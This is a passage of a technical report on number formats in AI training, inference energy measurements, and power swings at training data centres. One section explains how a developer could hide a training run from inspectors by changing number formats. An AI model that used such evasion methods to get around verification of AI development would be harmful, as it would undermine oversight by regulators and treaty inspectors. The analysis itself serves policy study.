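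To test the effect on training, they collected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound training method should bring the model close to 100% on these problems. They ran the experiment with two training programs, so the results below are given as ranges. GRPO is a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Method | Format | Best accuracy in training | Outcome |
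|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | BF16 | 73–84% | collapsed |
| GRPO, correction for each token | BF16 | 82–88% | collapsed |
| GRPO, correction for each whole answer | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Simple method with answer weights | FP16 | 99% | stable |

The FP16 model also scored 39% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 34% for the best BF16 model. Existing versions of the two GRPO corrections need an extra forward pass, which adds about 25% to the computation needed for training.

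Further tests suggested that the mismatch was the cause, rather than the quality of BF16 answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored about the same in BF16, FP16 and FP32. Training in BF16 also became stable when the generating copy used FP32, but generation was then nearly three times slower. FP16 also gave better results than BF16 with a dense 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Qi and colleagues warn that FP16's narrow range could cause overflows in extremely large models.

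Developers can instead accept more mismatch in return for speed. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* reports reinforcement learning with updates in NVFP4 and generation in FP8. With a correction for the mismatch, the result was within 2% of a run entirely in BF16. *BitDecoding-FP4* reports experiments with BF16 weights and a 4-bit KV cache during generation.

### Whether number format can identify training

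Number format cannot reliably show whether a job is training or inference. The idea would have been more plausible when most training used BF16 and 8-bit or 4-bit numbers were mainly a way to serve finished models. Every major format now has a use on both sides:

| Format | Use in training | Use in inference |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | reinforcement learning | Mamba summaries in Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| BF16 | pretraining | attention layers in 4-bit models |
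| FP8 | DeepSeek-V3 | weights, activations and KV caches |
| NVFP4 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | weights, activations and KV caches |
| INT8 | research methods | Mamba summaries |

Integer formats are the closest thing to a sign of inference, because the large training runs described here use floating-point numbers. But Agrusa and colleagues list several research methods for training in INT8 and even INT4, and the newest NVIDIA chips run INT8 slowly, whether for training or inference.

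Stochastic rounding, which 4-bit training uses mainly to keep gradients unbiased, does not reliably indicate training either, because NVIDIA also uses it in serving, to store the Mamba summaries of Nemotron 3 Ultra. Gradients and optimiser averages do distinguish training from inference, but an inspector would need access to the chip's memory or the operator's code to find them. An inspector with that access would learn little more from the number format.

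To hide a training run, a developer could also change its number format with little penalty. If inspectors treated FP4 as a sign of serving, the developer could train in NVFP4, which would raise the loss by around 1%. If they treated FP4 as suspicious, the developer could go back to BF16, which would have made a run like that of Dory1.0-4B take about 20% longer. In reinforcement learning, the developer may not need to disguise anything, because the chips that generate the model's outputs can use the same formats and software as a commercial service.

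Removing number formats from a chip would not make it inference-only. Without BF16 and FP32, it could not run the 4-bit training methods described above, but it also could not serve Beam or Nemotron 3 Ultra as their developers intended. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) include inference-only chips among the tools that would need early development. They expect that a well-resourced state could often defeat attempts to classify a chip's work from outside signs such as power use. They consider a limit on the bandwidth between groups of chips more promising, because training has to move gradients between groups, while a text service only has to move text.

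## Bench measurements of serving speed and energy

The formulas for decode predict that larger batches save much energy and that a chip reads 8-bit weights twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Researchers can check these predictions on a test bench, where they load an open model onto a few GPUs, send it a fixed set of prompts and record the time and energy used. In January 2026, Chung and colleagues published measurements of 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 GPUs. Smaller studies cover conditions that study did not focus on, such as serving one request at a time.

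### Measuring energy on a test bench

NVIDIA's GPUs keep a running total of the energy they have used, which software can read before and after a job. Software can also read a GPU's power draw, but Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* that on H100-generation chips this reading is an average over one second. A decode step usually takes less than a tenth of a second, so power readings average short jobs together.

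Chung and colleagues measure energy per token on a busy server. They run each model in the serving program vLLM, wait until the batch is full, and divide the energy used from then on by the number of tokens generated. Their measurements therefore exclude start-up and the quiet hours that a real service has.

GPU counters don't measure the energy used by the rest of the server. In *TokenPowerBench*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also read sensors for the CPUs, the memory and the whole server, and found that GPUs typically account for over 60% of the energy. *MLPerf Power* (2024), an industry method for measuring complete systems, has produced 1,841 measurements from 60 systems. According to Niu and colleagues, it often needs expensive external meters.

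Studies also differ in whether they count idle power. Wang and colleagues subtract it, while Verma includes the 69 watts that an H100 draws when idle. For a model that drew 259 watts in Verma's tests, subtracting the idle power would reduce the reported energy by about a quarter.

The serving software can matter more than any of this. On one H100, Verma ran the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B in Transformers, Hugging Face's research library, and in vLLM. Transformers produced 24 tokens per second with one prompt at a time and 654 with batches of 32. vLLM, which arranges its own batches, produced 13,393. A roofline estimate based on memory bandwidth puts the limit for a single request at about 209 tokens per second. vLLM reached 140 in a separate test, so the estimate was reasonable for good software but far too optimistic for Transformers.

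Two of the energy studies, one by Vellaisamy and colleagues and the other *Understanding Efficiency* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026), nevertheless relied largely on the Transformers library, so their absolute figures are probably higher than those of a commercial service. At a batch size of 16, for example, Vellaisamy and colleagues measured 0.55 joules per token for Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, while Verma measured 0.29 on an H100.

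| Study | GPUs | Software | Energy counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | H100, B200 | vLLM | GPUs, with full batches |
| Verma | H100 | vLLM | GPU, including idle power |
| Niu and colleagues | H100 | vLLM and three others | GPUs and the rest of the server |
| Delavande and colleagues | H100 | Transformers and a Hugging Face server | GPU and processor, with an estimate for memory |
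| Vellaisamy and colleagues | H100, H200 | Transformers | GPU, from prompt to last token |
| Wang and colleagues | A100 | vLLM | GPU, minus idle power |

### Chat replies and reasoning replies

Qwen 3 32B is a dense model that can answer directly or reason at length first, so it allows a comparison with the weights held constant. Chung and colleagues ran it both ways on a single B200:

| | Chat | Reasoning |
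|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token, batch of 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per token, largest batch | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per reply | 95 J | 2,192 J |

A reasoning reply used 23 times as much energy as a chat reply. It was 11 times as long, and each token used about twice as much energy. Reasoning replies have larger KV caches, so fewer requests fit in a batch, but even at the same batch size each token used 1.5 times as much energy. Across all the models tested, a chat reply used an average of 184 joules and a reasoning reply 4,625.

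This matters for any attempt to infer a site's activity from its electricity supply. A site with one megawatt for its GPUs, running Qwen 3 32B at these rates, could produce about 10,500 chat replies or 460 reasoning replies per second. Chung and colleagues point out that tokens per second per watt is the inverse of energy per token, so operators short of power have a strong reason to reduce the energy used per token.

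Adding an image to the prompt multiplied energy per output token by 1.1 to 5.2, and adding video multiplied it by 1.3 to 15. Part of the increase occurred because the server's CPUs could not prepare these inputs fast enough to keep the GPU busy. Models that generate video used between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules per clip.

Parameter count is only a rough guide to energy use. Qwen 3 30B A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, used 3.56 times less energy per token than the dense 32B model. The 235-billion-parameter version has only 22 billion active parameters, but it used more energy per token than the dense 32B model because its weights need several GPUs.

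For dense models, Wang and colleagues found that energy grew almost in proportion to size between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on one A100. Niu and colleagues tested models from 1 to 70 billion parameters on a server with four H100s, and energy per token rose only 7.3-fold. That is much slower than the 70-fold growth in parameters, although they describe it as faster. A 1-billion-parameter model probably leaves most of a four-GPU server idle, which makes its measured energy per token high for its size.

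### How much larger batches save

Chung and colleagues found that increasing the batch size can reduce energy per token by a factor of three to five. The saving levels off once the GPU is fully occupied, which happened at a batch of around 512 for a 30-billion-parameter coding model on one B200. DeepSeek-R1 on eight B200s ran out of memory before its GPUs were fully occupied. Larger batches also made users wait longer for each token and raised the GPU's power draw.

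Verma reports a much larger saving, by a factor of 43 to 47, when the batch size rises from 1 to 64. The energy figures below are in joules per output token on a single H100.

| Model | Batch 1 | Batch 16 | Batch 64 | Saving, 1 to 64 | Saving, 16 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.70 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 47× | 3.2× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.03 | 0.29 | 0.091 | 44× | 3.2× |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.85 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 43× | 2.9× |
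| Qwen3-32B, 4-bit weights | 8.16 | 0.60 | 0.227 | 36× | 2.6× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.67 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 32× | 3.1× |

The range of 43 to 47 applies only to the three dense models in BF16. Savings were smaller for the mixture-of-experts model, as expected when each expert receives only a fraction of the batch.

The two studies' results are consistent given their different starting batch sizes. Most of Verma's saving comes from increasing the batch from 1 to 16 requests, which cuts energy by a factor of 10 to 15. Going from 16 to 64 cuts it by a further factor of about 3. Chung and colleagues mainly compared servers that were already handling several requests, and the smallest batches in their comparison of number formats were 8 to 16. Niu and colleagues started at 32 and found a two- to threefold saving up to a batch of 1,024.

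A published energy rating therefore means little unless it states the batch size. Chung and colleagues note that Hugging Face's AI Energy Score tests models at a batch size of 1. Based on Verma's figures, such a test would overstate the energy use of a service running batches of 64 by a factor of 32 to 47.

Verma's results also provide a check on the earlier calculations. For Qwen3-32B, the energy coefficients that Vartziotis and colleagues use predict 6.0 joules per token at a batch size of 1 and 0.13 at 64. This 47-fold reduction is close to the 43-fold one Verma measured. But the measured energy was more than twice the prediction at both batch sizes, probably because the coefficients leave out the static power a GPU draws throughout the job.

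Batching can raise throughput with only a modest increase in waiting time. In Verma's tests of Qwen3-8B, with answers limited to 256 tokens, increasing the batch size from 1 to 128 raised throughput from 140 to 10,230 tokens per second and latency from 1.8 to 2.8 seconds. Continuous batching, in which new requests join as others finish, reached 17,686 tokens per second, but latency rose to 6.5 seconds. All the requests were available from the start, which is more favourable than real traffic.

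In Verma's tests, speculative decoding with a specially trained drafting model raised throughput by 13 to 30% at batch sizes of 4 to 64, far less than the doubling that Epoch AI considers possible. A simpler method that guesses repeated phrases cut the speed by more than half at a batch size of 1.

Delavande and colleagues tested how the timing of requests affects batching. Llama 3.1 8B used about 430 joules per request when Transformers handled requests in sequence, and about 35 joules on a Hugging Face server with continuous batching. With one request arriving every half second, they report only 4 joules per request, a hundredfold reduction from sequential handling. The 4-joule figure cannot include all the energy the GPU used, because they put its idle power at around 120 watts, which comes to 60 joules every half second.

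### How long conversations reduce the saving

Vellaisamy and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B on an H200 to measure how much a growing KV cache reduces the energy saved by batching. With 512-token prompts and 512-token answers, a batch of 16 used 11.2 times less energy per token than a single request. With 4,096-token prompts and 512-token answers, it used 3.7 times less.

Long conversations also limit the batch size. Verma found that vLLM had room for 245,088 tokens of cache after loading a 14-billion-parameter model onto an H100. That is enough for 119 conversations of 2,048 tokens each, but only 7 conversations of 32,768 tokens each.

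Very long answers had an even stronger effect in the tests by Vellaisamy and colleagues. With 16 requests at a time, Llama 3.1 8B used 0.55 joules per token for answers of 128 tokens and 2.36 for answers of 8,192. Each step would read only about 1.5 times as many bytes of weights and cache on average, so cache reading does not fully explain the fourfold increase in energy per token. Most of their tests used a basic version of the attention code, which may handle a growing cache inefficiently.

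### Energy in prefill and decode

Prefill uses more power than decode but finishes much sooner. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 GPU with four prompts of 2,048 tokens each. When the model produced only one token per prompt, so that nearly all the work was prefill, the GPU was active 98% of the time and drew 559 watts. When the model produced 128 tokens per prompt, the GPU was active 57% of the time and drew 273 watts on average.

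The lower power did not mean lower energy. With 16 prompts of 2,048 tokens, the server used 1,028 joules to read them and produce the first token of each answer. Extending each answer to 512 tokens brought the total to 11,455 joules. That is 0.03 joules per prompt token and 1.3 joules per additional output token, a ratio of about 40. Adding long prompts can therefore make an energy-per-token figure look better if it combines the two kinds of token.

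Dividing total energy by output tokens has the opposite problem, because it spreads the energy used to process the prompt over the answer. In one test with Llama 3.2 1B, increasing the answer from 10 to 512 tokens reduced energy per output token from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, although total energy for the batch rose from 1,190 to 5,930 joules. Vellaisamy and colleagues therefore recommend reporting energy per request as well as per token.

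Wang and colleagues concluded that prefill uses a negligible share of the energy. On an A100, producing 256 tokens took about 440 joules whether the prompt had 16 tokens or 2,048, and each output token added 1.72 joules. But their method may have missed part of the prefill, because they sampled power only every 100 milliseconds and, by their own timings, a 7-billion-parameter model reads 2,048 tokens in about 64 milliseconds.

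Their conclusion also does not hold for long prompts in large batches. As the batch grows, energy per token falls sharply for decode but not for prefill, which is compute-bound, so prefill's share of the total rises. Niu and colleagues found that energy per token for Llama 3 70B roughly tripled as prompts grew from around 2,000 tokens to 10,000.

Small models are an exception to the rule that prefill is compute-bound. When Vellaisamy and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B on an H100 and increased the batch from one 512-token prompt to four, prefill time stayed between 25 and 29 milliseconds, and prompt tokens processed per joule rose from 85 to 220. With one prompt, the GPU had been idle much of the time, waiting for instructions from the CPU, and the extra prompts filled some of that idle time.

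### When fewer bits save energy

Chung and colleagues found that FP8 took longer than BF16 at the smallest batch sizes they compared. If decode were limited only by reading weights, switching from BF16 to FP8 would halve the time at any small batch size. Negative numbers in the table mean that FP8 used less energy or time than BF16.

| Batch size | FP8 used less energy in | Median change in energy | Range | Median change in latency |
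|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 comparisons | +30% | +13% to +56% | +7% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% | −12% to +32% | −12% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% | −29% to 0% | −11% |

Suppose a decode step in BF16 takes 20 milliseconds, of which the chip spends 10 reading weights and 10 on everything else, such as reading the cache and exchanging results with other chips. With 8-bit weights, the reading takes 5 milliseconds and the step takes 15, which saves a quarter of the time instead of the predicted half. If scaling and rounding the activations then adds 6 milliseconds, the step takes 21 and FP8 is slower than BF16.

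The GPU draws static power throughout these extra operations, so they use energy even though they involve little arithmetic. In a larger batch, they account for a smaller share of the step, and there is enough arithmetic for the faster FP8 units to offset the extra operations.

Changing the number format can also change how the software divides work across GPUs. For one 480-billion-parameter coding model, vLLM could not divide attention in FP8 the way it did in BF16. Some GPUs then had to wait for others that were processing longer conversations, and the FP8 version used more time and energy than the BF16 version at every batch size.

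Niu and colleagues obtained a larger and more consistent saving with Llama 3 405B. Quantising its weights from FP16 to FP8 reduced energy per token by roughly 30% under light, busy and very heavy loads. Under the heaviest load, energy per batch fell from 45,000 to 32,000 joules and throughput rose from 48 to 63 tokens per second. The same work therefore took 24% less time, which accounts for most of the energy saving. The model's 16-bit weights take up 810 gigabytes, so reading them is probably a larger part of each step than in a small model, which may explain why FP8 helped even under light load.

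Delavande and colleagues were the most pessimistic, concluding that lower precision saves energy only when the work is compute-bound. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on an H100. In prefill, the larger models used up to four times less energy in 16-bit or 8-bit formats than in FP32. Few operators serve models in FP32, so this baseline makes the savings look large. In decode, 16-bit formats made almost no difference, 4-bit weights used about as much energy as FP32, and INT8 often used two to three times as much.

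They attribute the INT8 result to the many small conversion jobs that their quantisation software, bitsandbytes, sends to the GPU. The GPU draws around 120 watts while idle between jobs. If it is idle for much of each step when running a small model, shortening the computation saves little energy.

Verma's results show that memory-bound decode can benefit from fewer bits. With 4-bit weights, Qwen3-32B used 36% less energy than in BF16 at a batch size of 1, 32% less at 16 and 24% less at 64. The saving was greatest where reading weights mattered most, as the roofline model predicts, but was far below the 75% reduction in weight bytes. Verma used conversion code designed for fast 4-bit serving and a larger model than Delavande and colleagues did, and both probably helped.

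An energy standard could not safely assume that 8-bit or 4-bit serving saves a fixed share of energy. In some measurements, 8-bit formats cut the energy used in decode by about 30%, and in others they doubled or tripled it, although the worst results come from software that a large service would have little reason to use.

### Newer chips and more chips

A newer GPU usually uses less energy per token despite its higher rated power. Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the older H100 under the same limits of 50, 100 and 250 milliseconds between tokens. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median reduction of 35%. Its energy use ranged from 82% less than the H100's to 53% more.

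The H100 sometimes used less energy than the newer B200 under the 50-millisecond limit. For Qwen 3 30B A3B, two H100s could serve 128 requests at once within the limit, while one B200 could serve only 64, and batching more requests saved more energy than using the newer chip.

Faster memory can save energy even when arithmetic is no faster. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that dense models used 16 to 39% less energy per token on an H200 NVL than on an H100, although the H200 NVL has slower arithmetic and would have a TPP about 16% lower. The H200 NVL also has a lower power limit and was in a different server, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

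Using more GPUs for the same batch normally uses more energy, because the chips spend time exchanging results and each has less work to do. In tests by Chung and colleagues, adding GPUs at a fixed batch size always raised energy per token on B200s and did so in 93% of cases on H100s. It usually reduced latency, so operators may still choose to do it.

The exception is a model that leaves too little memory for a large batch. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on one H100, but the remaining memory limited the batch to 64. A second H100 raised the limit to 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%. One B200, which has more memory, could handle a batch of 3,072, so a second one only added overhead.

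When running Qwen 3 235B A22B, two B200 GPUs used less energy per token than four at the same batch size. But four had room for much larger batches, which cut energy use to about 0.4 joules per token, the lowest figure for that model.

Whether a second GPU speeds up serving also depends on the type of work. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B on one A100 and then split each layer across two. Throughput fell from 22.2 to 20.5 tokens per second for short prompts with longer answers. It rose from 8.2 to 11.2 for 4,096-token prompts with very short answers, because prefill had enough arithmetic to divide between the GPUs.

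Niu and colleagues spread Llama 3 405B and two other large models over 16 H100s, four to a server, and found that dividing every layer across all 16 used the least energy, 40 to more than 60 joules per token less than the worst arrangement. This conflicts with the usual advice to keep tensor parallelism inside an NVLink domain. They attribute the result to pipeline parallelism leaving some GPUs idle. Their system used tens of joules per token, about a hundred times as much as in the best B200 results for a 235-billion-parameter model, so the finding may not apply to well-filled servers.

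### Rack-scale systems

The best open evidence on racks with large NVLink domains comes from MLPerf Inference, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies submit their own systems, which must meet set accuracy targets. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists results for its chips from version 6.1, published in September 2026. Dividing each total by the number of GPUs gives the following throughput for DeepSeek-R1, in tokens per second per GPU:

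| System | No time limit | At most 80 ms per token | At most 15 ms per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (preview) | 16,400 | 16,300 | 9,100 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 9,400 | 7,000 | 3,600 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 7,300 | 5,600 | 3,300 |
| Server with 8 B200s | 7,400 | 7,000 | not listed |

The GB200 and GB300 racks each connect 72 GPUs, of the B200 and B300 generations respectively. Their results in the first two columns come from four racks, and those in the last column come from one. Requiring a token every 15 milliseconds reduced the GB300's output per GPU by more than 60%, so a rack's capacity depends heavily on how fast users expect answers.

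Without a time limit, the eight-GPU server produced as many tokens per GPU as the GB200 racks. The large NVLink domain becomes valuable when users want fast responses. This is clearest for Qwen3-VL 235B, a model that reads images and text, on two systems with the same generation of GPU. The table gives queries per second per GPU:

| Time limit per query | GB300 rack, 72 GPUs | B300 server, 8 GPUs | Rack's advantage |
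|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 16.5 | 1.1× |
| 12 seconds | 16.8 | 14.5 | 1.2× |
| 1.5 seconds | 4.8 | 1.6 | 3.0× |

A rack can spread the experts over more GPUs, so each GPU reads fewer weights per step. Different companies submitted the two systems, and software differences may account for part of the gap.

NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* advertises up to 3.7 times the throughput for Vera Rubin compared with the GB300. That matches the Qwen3-VL result with the 1.5-second limit. For DeepSeek-R1, Vera Rubin's throughput is 1.7 times the GB300's without a time limit and 2.5 times with the strictest limit.

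Serving scales easily beyond one rack. NVIDIA reports 99% scaling efficiency for four GB300 racks, meaning they produced almost four times the output of one. In the previous round, the four racks communicated over InfiniBand, an ordinary data-centre network, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. This supports the calculation that extra copies of a model put little traffic on the network between racks. A cap on bandwidth between racks would probably have little effect on such serving, but a cap on the size of the NVLink domain could slow its fastest responses.

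Software updates change these results quickly. In September 2025, NVIDIA reported 2,907 tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek-R1 on a GB300 rack with time limits. It reported 556 per GPU on an eight-GPU H200 server, a figure MLCommons had not verified. Six months later, the cloud company Nebius got up to 2.7 times as many tokens from the same type of GB300 system, according to NVIDIA. An official who estimated a country's serving capacity from its chips and a year-old benchmark could therefore be off by a factor of two or more.

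NVIDIA's list includes no power figures for these language-model results. A rough estimate is possible for the eight-GPU B200 server, because NVIDIA's own version draws at most 14,300 watts. At 58,913 tokens per second, that is at most about 0.24 joules per token for the whole server, excluding cooling. There is no comparable public measurement for the racks, so the effect of their larger NVLink domains on energy use is not yet known.

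## Power and energy records from training runs and serving fleets

Test benches run one job at a time on a few GPUs and keep them busy. Real clusters contain broken hardware, idle spare machines and thousands of GPUs that wait for one another, and demand changes from hour to hour. Few operators publish records of these conditions. The best public records for training come from a US national laboratory, Meta and Microsoft, and those for serving come mainly from Google and DeepSeek.

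### Training servers and their power ratings

NVIDIA rates a server with eight H100 GPUs at 10.2 kilowatts. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured one at Brookhaven National Laboratory while it trained a version of Llama 2 13B to answer questions about images. The server drew a median of 7.9 kilowatts and a maximum of 8.4, although its GPUs were 93% busy on average. Even a stress test that pushed the GPUs and CPUs to their limits reached only 8.5 kilowatts. An idle server drew 1.9 kilowatts.

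Two common ways of estimating energy would each have been off by 29% for this job. Multiplying its duration by the server's rated power would have overstated the energy. Using the GPUs' ratings of 700 watts each would have understated it, because those ratings exclude the CPUs, memory and fans.

Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, added records that a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud, had submitted to the MLPerf training benchmark. Across nine jobs on up to 64 servers, average power never exceeded 76% of the rating. The company had run one of these jobs, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to a set quality, on clusters of three sizes:

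| Servers | Average power per server | Duration | Energy, computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 kW | 30 minutes | 3.4 kWh |
| 8 | 7.7 kW | 5 minutes | 5.4 kWh |
| 64 | 5.9 kW | 2 minutes | 12.1 kWh |

The largest cluster finished about 17 times faster than the single server but used 3.6 times as much energy. The job was probably too small for 512 GPUs, which would have spent much of their time waiting. In a 64-server run of a GPT-3-sized model, each GPU had far more work to do, and the servers drew an average of 7.7 kilowatts each. The energy a training job uses therefore depends on how its developer spreads the work across GPUs as well as on the number of operations.

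### Utilisation in Meta's Llama 3 run

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports utilisation of 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384. Utilisation fell to 38% in the final stage, when Meta trained the model on texts of up to 131,072 tokens. The 40% assumed in the earlier calculations is therefore realistic for a large H100 run.

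Utilisation doesn't account for the time a run loses to faults. The job stopped 466 times during 54 days of pretraining, and 419 of those stops were unexpected. Meta traced about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. One failed GPU can force the whole job to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Useful training still took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. At 41% utilisation, the GPUs therefore used at least 37% of their total capacity for the model's own arithmetic.

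Meta did not give an energy total in these results, but energy use can be estimated from the speed of the run. Each GPU performed about 400 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 165 tokens per second by the 6N rule. At the GPU's rated 700 watts, that comes to about 4.3 joules per token for the GPUs alone.

Most energy figures for newer frontier models are outside estimates. Ostrovsky, for example, compares the energy used in the final training of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, to the annual electricity use of a town of 4,000 Americans.

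### Power limits at a 150-megawatt site

The most detailed record from 2026 covers a Meta site with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, which are from the same generation as the B200. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta chose the number of GPUs and the power each could draw.

A GB200 GPU can draw up to 1,200 watts. In Meta's simulations, a limit of 1,000 watts reduced each GPU's training speed by only 5% while cutting its power by 17%. The loss is small because memory bandwidth stays constant down to about 1,000 watts, and communication between chips hardly depends on GPU power. The lower limit leaves power for more GPUs, so the whole site would train about 9% faster. Meta planned for 960 watts per GPU and raised the limit to 1,020 after measuring the finished racks.

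The site can supply about 1,800 watts per GPU, and the GPU's own power limit is 56% of that. CPUs, network equipment, storage and cooling use much of the rest. Meta initially expected the network that connects the GPUs to need 8 to 9% of the site's power.

Meta's site can run either training or inference. Meta sized the power supply for pretraining, which Ardestani and colleagues describe as the job that draws the most power. An operator that wants a site to handle either kind of work would do the same, so the size of a grid connection does not indicate which kind a site will do.

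### Why training makes power rise and fall

In each training update, the GPUs compute gradients and then communicate to pool them. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GPU can draw close to its rated power while computing and close to idle power while communicating. No GPU can start the next update until all of them have finished the current one, so their power rises and falls together. The paper comes from researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, and its data include readings from racks of H100s during a large training job.

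In the Brookhaven measurements, a server's power falls from 7.9 kilowatts to 1.9 when it goes idle, a drop of about 6 kilowatts. If all 2,048 servers in a 16,384-GPU job went idle at once, the site's power would drop by about 12 megawatts. Meta observed power swings of tens of megawatts during Llama 3 training, when all the GPUs waited for a checkpoint or for communication to finish, and when the whole job started or stopped.

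Unsynchronised servers produce much smaller swings in total power because their individual fluctuations partly cancel out. Suppose 10,000 servers each fluctuate by 2 kilowatts. If they rise and fall together, total power fluctuates by 20 megawatts. If they fluctuate independently, it fluctuates by about 2 kilowatts × √10,000, or 0.2 megawatts.

In the recording that Choukse and colleagues published, most of the power fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second). The main frequency depends on how long each training update takes. For Llama 3, a batch of 16 million tokens on 16,384 GPUs implies an update about every six seconds, or 0.17 hertz. Shorter pauses within an update add faster fluctuations.

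The model's design also matters. Training a dense model spends well over half of each update on computation, while a mixture-of-experts model limited by its network can spend more than half on communication, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). If power switches abruptly between a high and a low level, the size of the swing at the main frequency is

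amplitude = (2/π) × (high power − low power) × sin(πd)

where d is the share of time at high power. With a difference of 10 megawatts, the amplitude is 6.4 megawatts when computation takes half the time and 3.7 when it takes 80%. Real swings are somewhat smaller, because GPUs draw more than idle power while communicating and do not all switch at exactly the same moment.

These frequencies concern grid operators because a load that pulses at a natural frequency of part of the power system can build up oscillations. Choukse and colleagues list three ranges of natural frequencies: below 1 hertz for long transmission lines, 1 to 2.5 hertz for generators close to each other, and about 7 hertz and above for turbine shafts. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation that stopped only when the plant disconnected. The plant's output was swinging by about 200 megawatts,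 and Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job could cause a bigger swing.

Utilities have recorded such patterns from outside data centers. Dominion, a power company in Virginia, found a cycle of about 0.40 hertz in a year of data from synchrophasors, grid sensors that take many precisely timed readings per second. The review *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that engineers first mistook the cycle for a grid stability problem, and discusses it as an example of variation caused by AI workloads.

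There is still little public evidence on the exact shape of the swings. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares a rack from a multi-server training job with six fine-tuning jobs that each used one server. Swings between 0.2 and 1 hertz made up 30% of the rack's power variation, but less than 4% in the single-server jobs. However, the rack data come from the recording by Choukse and colleagues, of which only 152 seconds are usable.

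### How operators smooth the swings

Utilities may limit how fast a site's power draw rises or falls, how much it varies over short periods, and how much it varies at dangerous frequencies. Operators can comply in several ways.

The simplest method is to give the GPUs extra work while they wait. Microsoft's program Firefly monitors each GPU and starts extra matrix multiplications when activity drops, which slowed training by less than 5%. Meta's version runs all the time and backs off when it detects that the real job needs the chip. It can draw up to 800 watts per GPU, and it slowed training by less than 3%. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the training pulses on a cluster spanning the whole site. This method wastes energy because the extra calculations produce nothing.

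NVIDIA also built power smoothing into the GB200, which can keep a GPU's power above a chosen floor. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, setting the floor at 90% of rated power increased the job's energy use by 10.5%. They note that short peaks can still reach 110% of rated power, 20 percentage points above the floor. That variation would be too large for a utility that allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts.

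Sources disagree on how long the built-in feature lasts. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. In *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, the cloud provider Oracle puts the feature's life at one to two years, depending on use, and prefers its own software for that reason.

Energy storage in the rack avoids most of the waste, because it charges while the GPUs communicate and discharges while they compute. The equipment costs more and takes up space. Storage large enough to cover the start and end of a job would be especially expensive, so Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage with smoothing on the GPU. NVIDIA's newer GB300 racks combine the two, according to the company's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*.

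A site that runs several training jobs can also smooth its total power draw by starting them at different times. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) compares three ways of timing jobs whose power cycles about once per second. Random start times reduced the standard deviation of total power by 41% compared with closely aligned ones, and carefully chosen start times reduced it by 47%. Staggering start times would do little for a site that devotes nearly all its GPUs to one job.

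### What Google's prompt figure measures

Google based its figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median Gemini text prompt on readings from the power supplies of its production servers, so the figure reflects real batch sizes and idle time. Google's method for finding the median limits how others can use the figure.

Several models answer Gemini prompts. Google calculates each model's average energy use per prompt, ranks the models by that average, and publishes the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt. If one model answered 60% of prompts at 0.24 watt-hours each and another answered 40% at 2 watt-hours each, the published median would be 0.24 watt-hours, but the average across all prompts would be 0.94.

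*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* justifies using the median by arguing that a small share of prompts, those with many tokens or run on little-used models, would distort an average. That is reasonable for describing a typical prompt. But total energy is the average multiplied by the number of prompts, and Google does not publish the average. Multiplying the 0.24 watt-hour median by Gemini's traffic could give a total that is much too low.

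The figure leaves out training, data storage, users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres. Google does not give the number of tokens in the median prompt, so outsiders cannot convert the figure to energy per token or compare it fairly with the figure for a model that writes longer answers.

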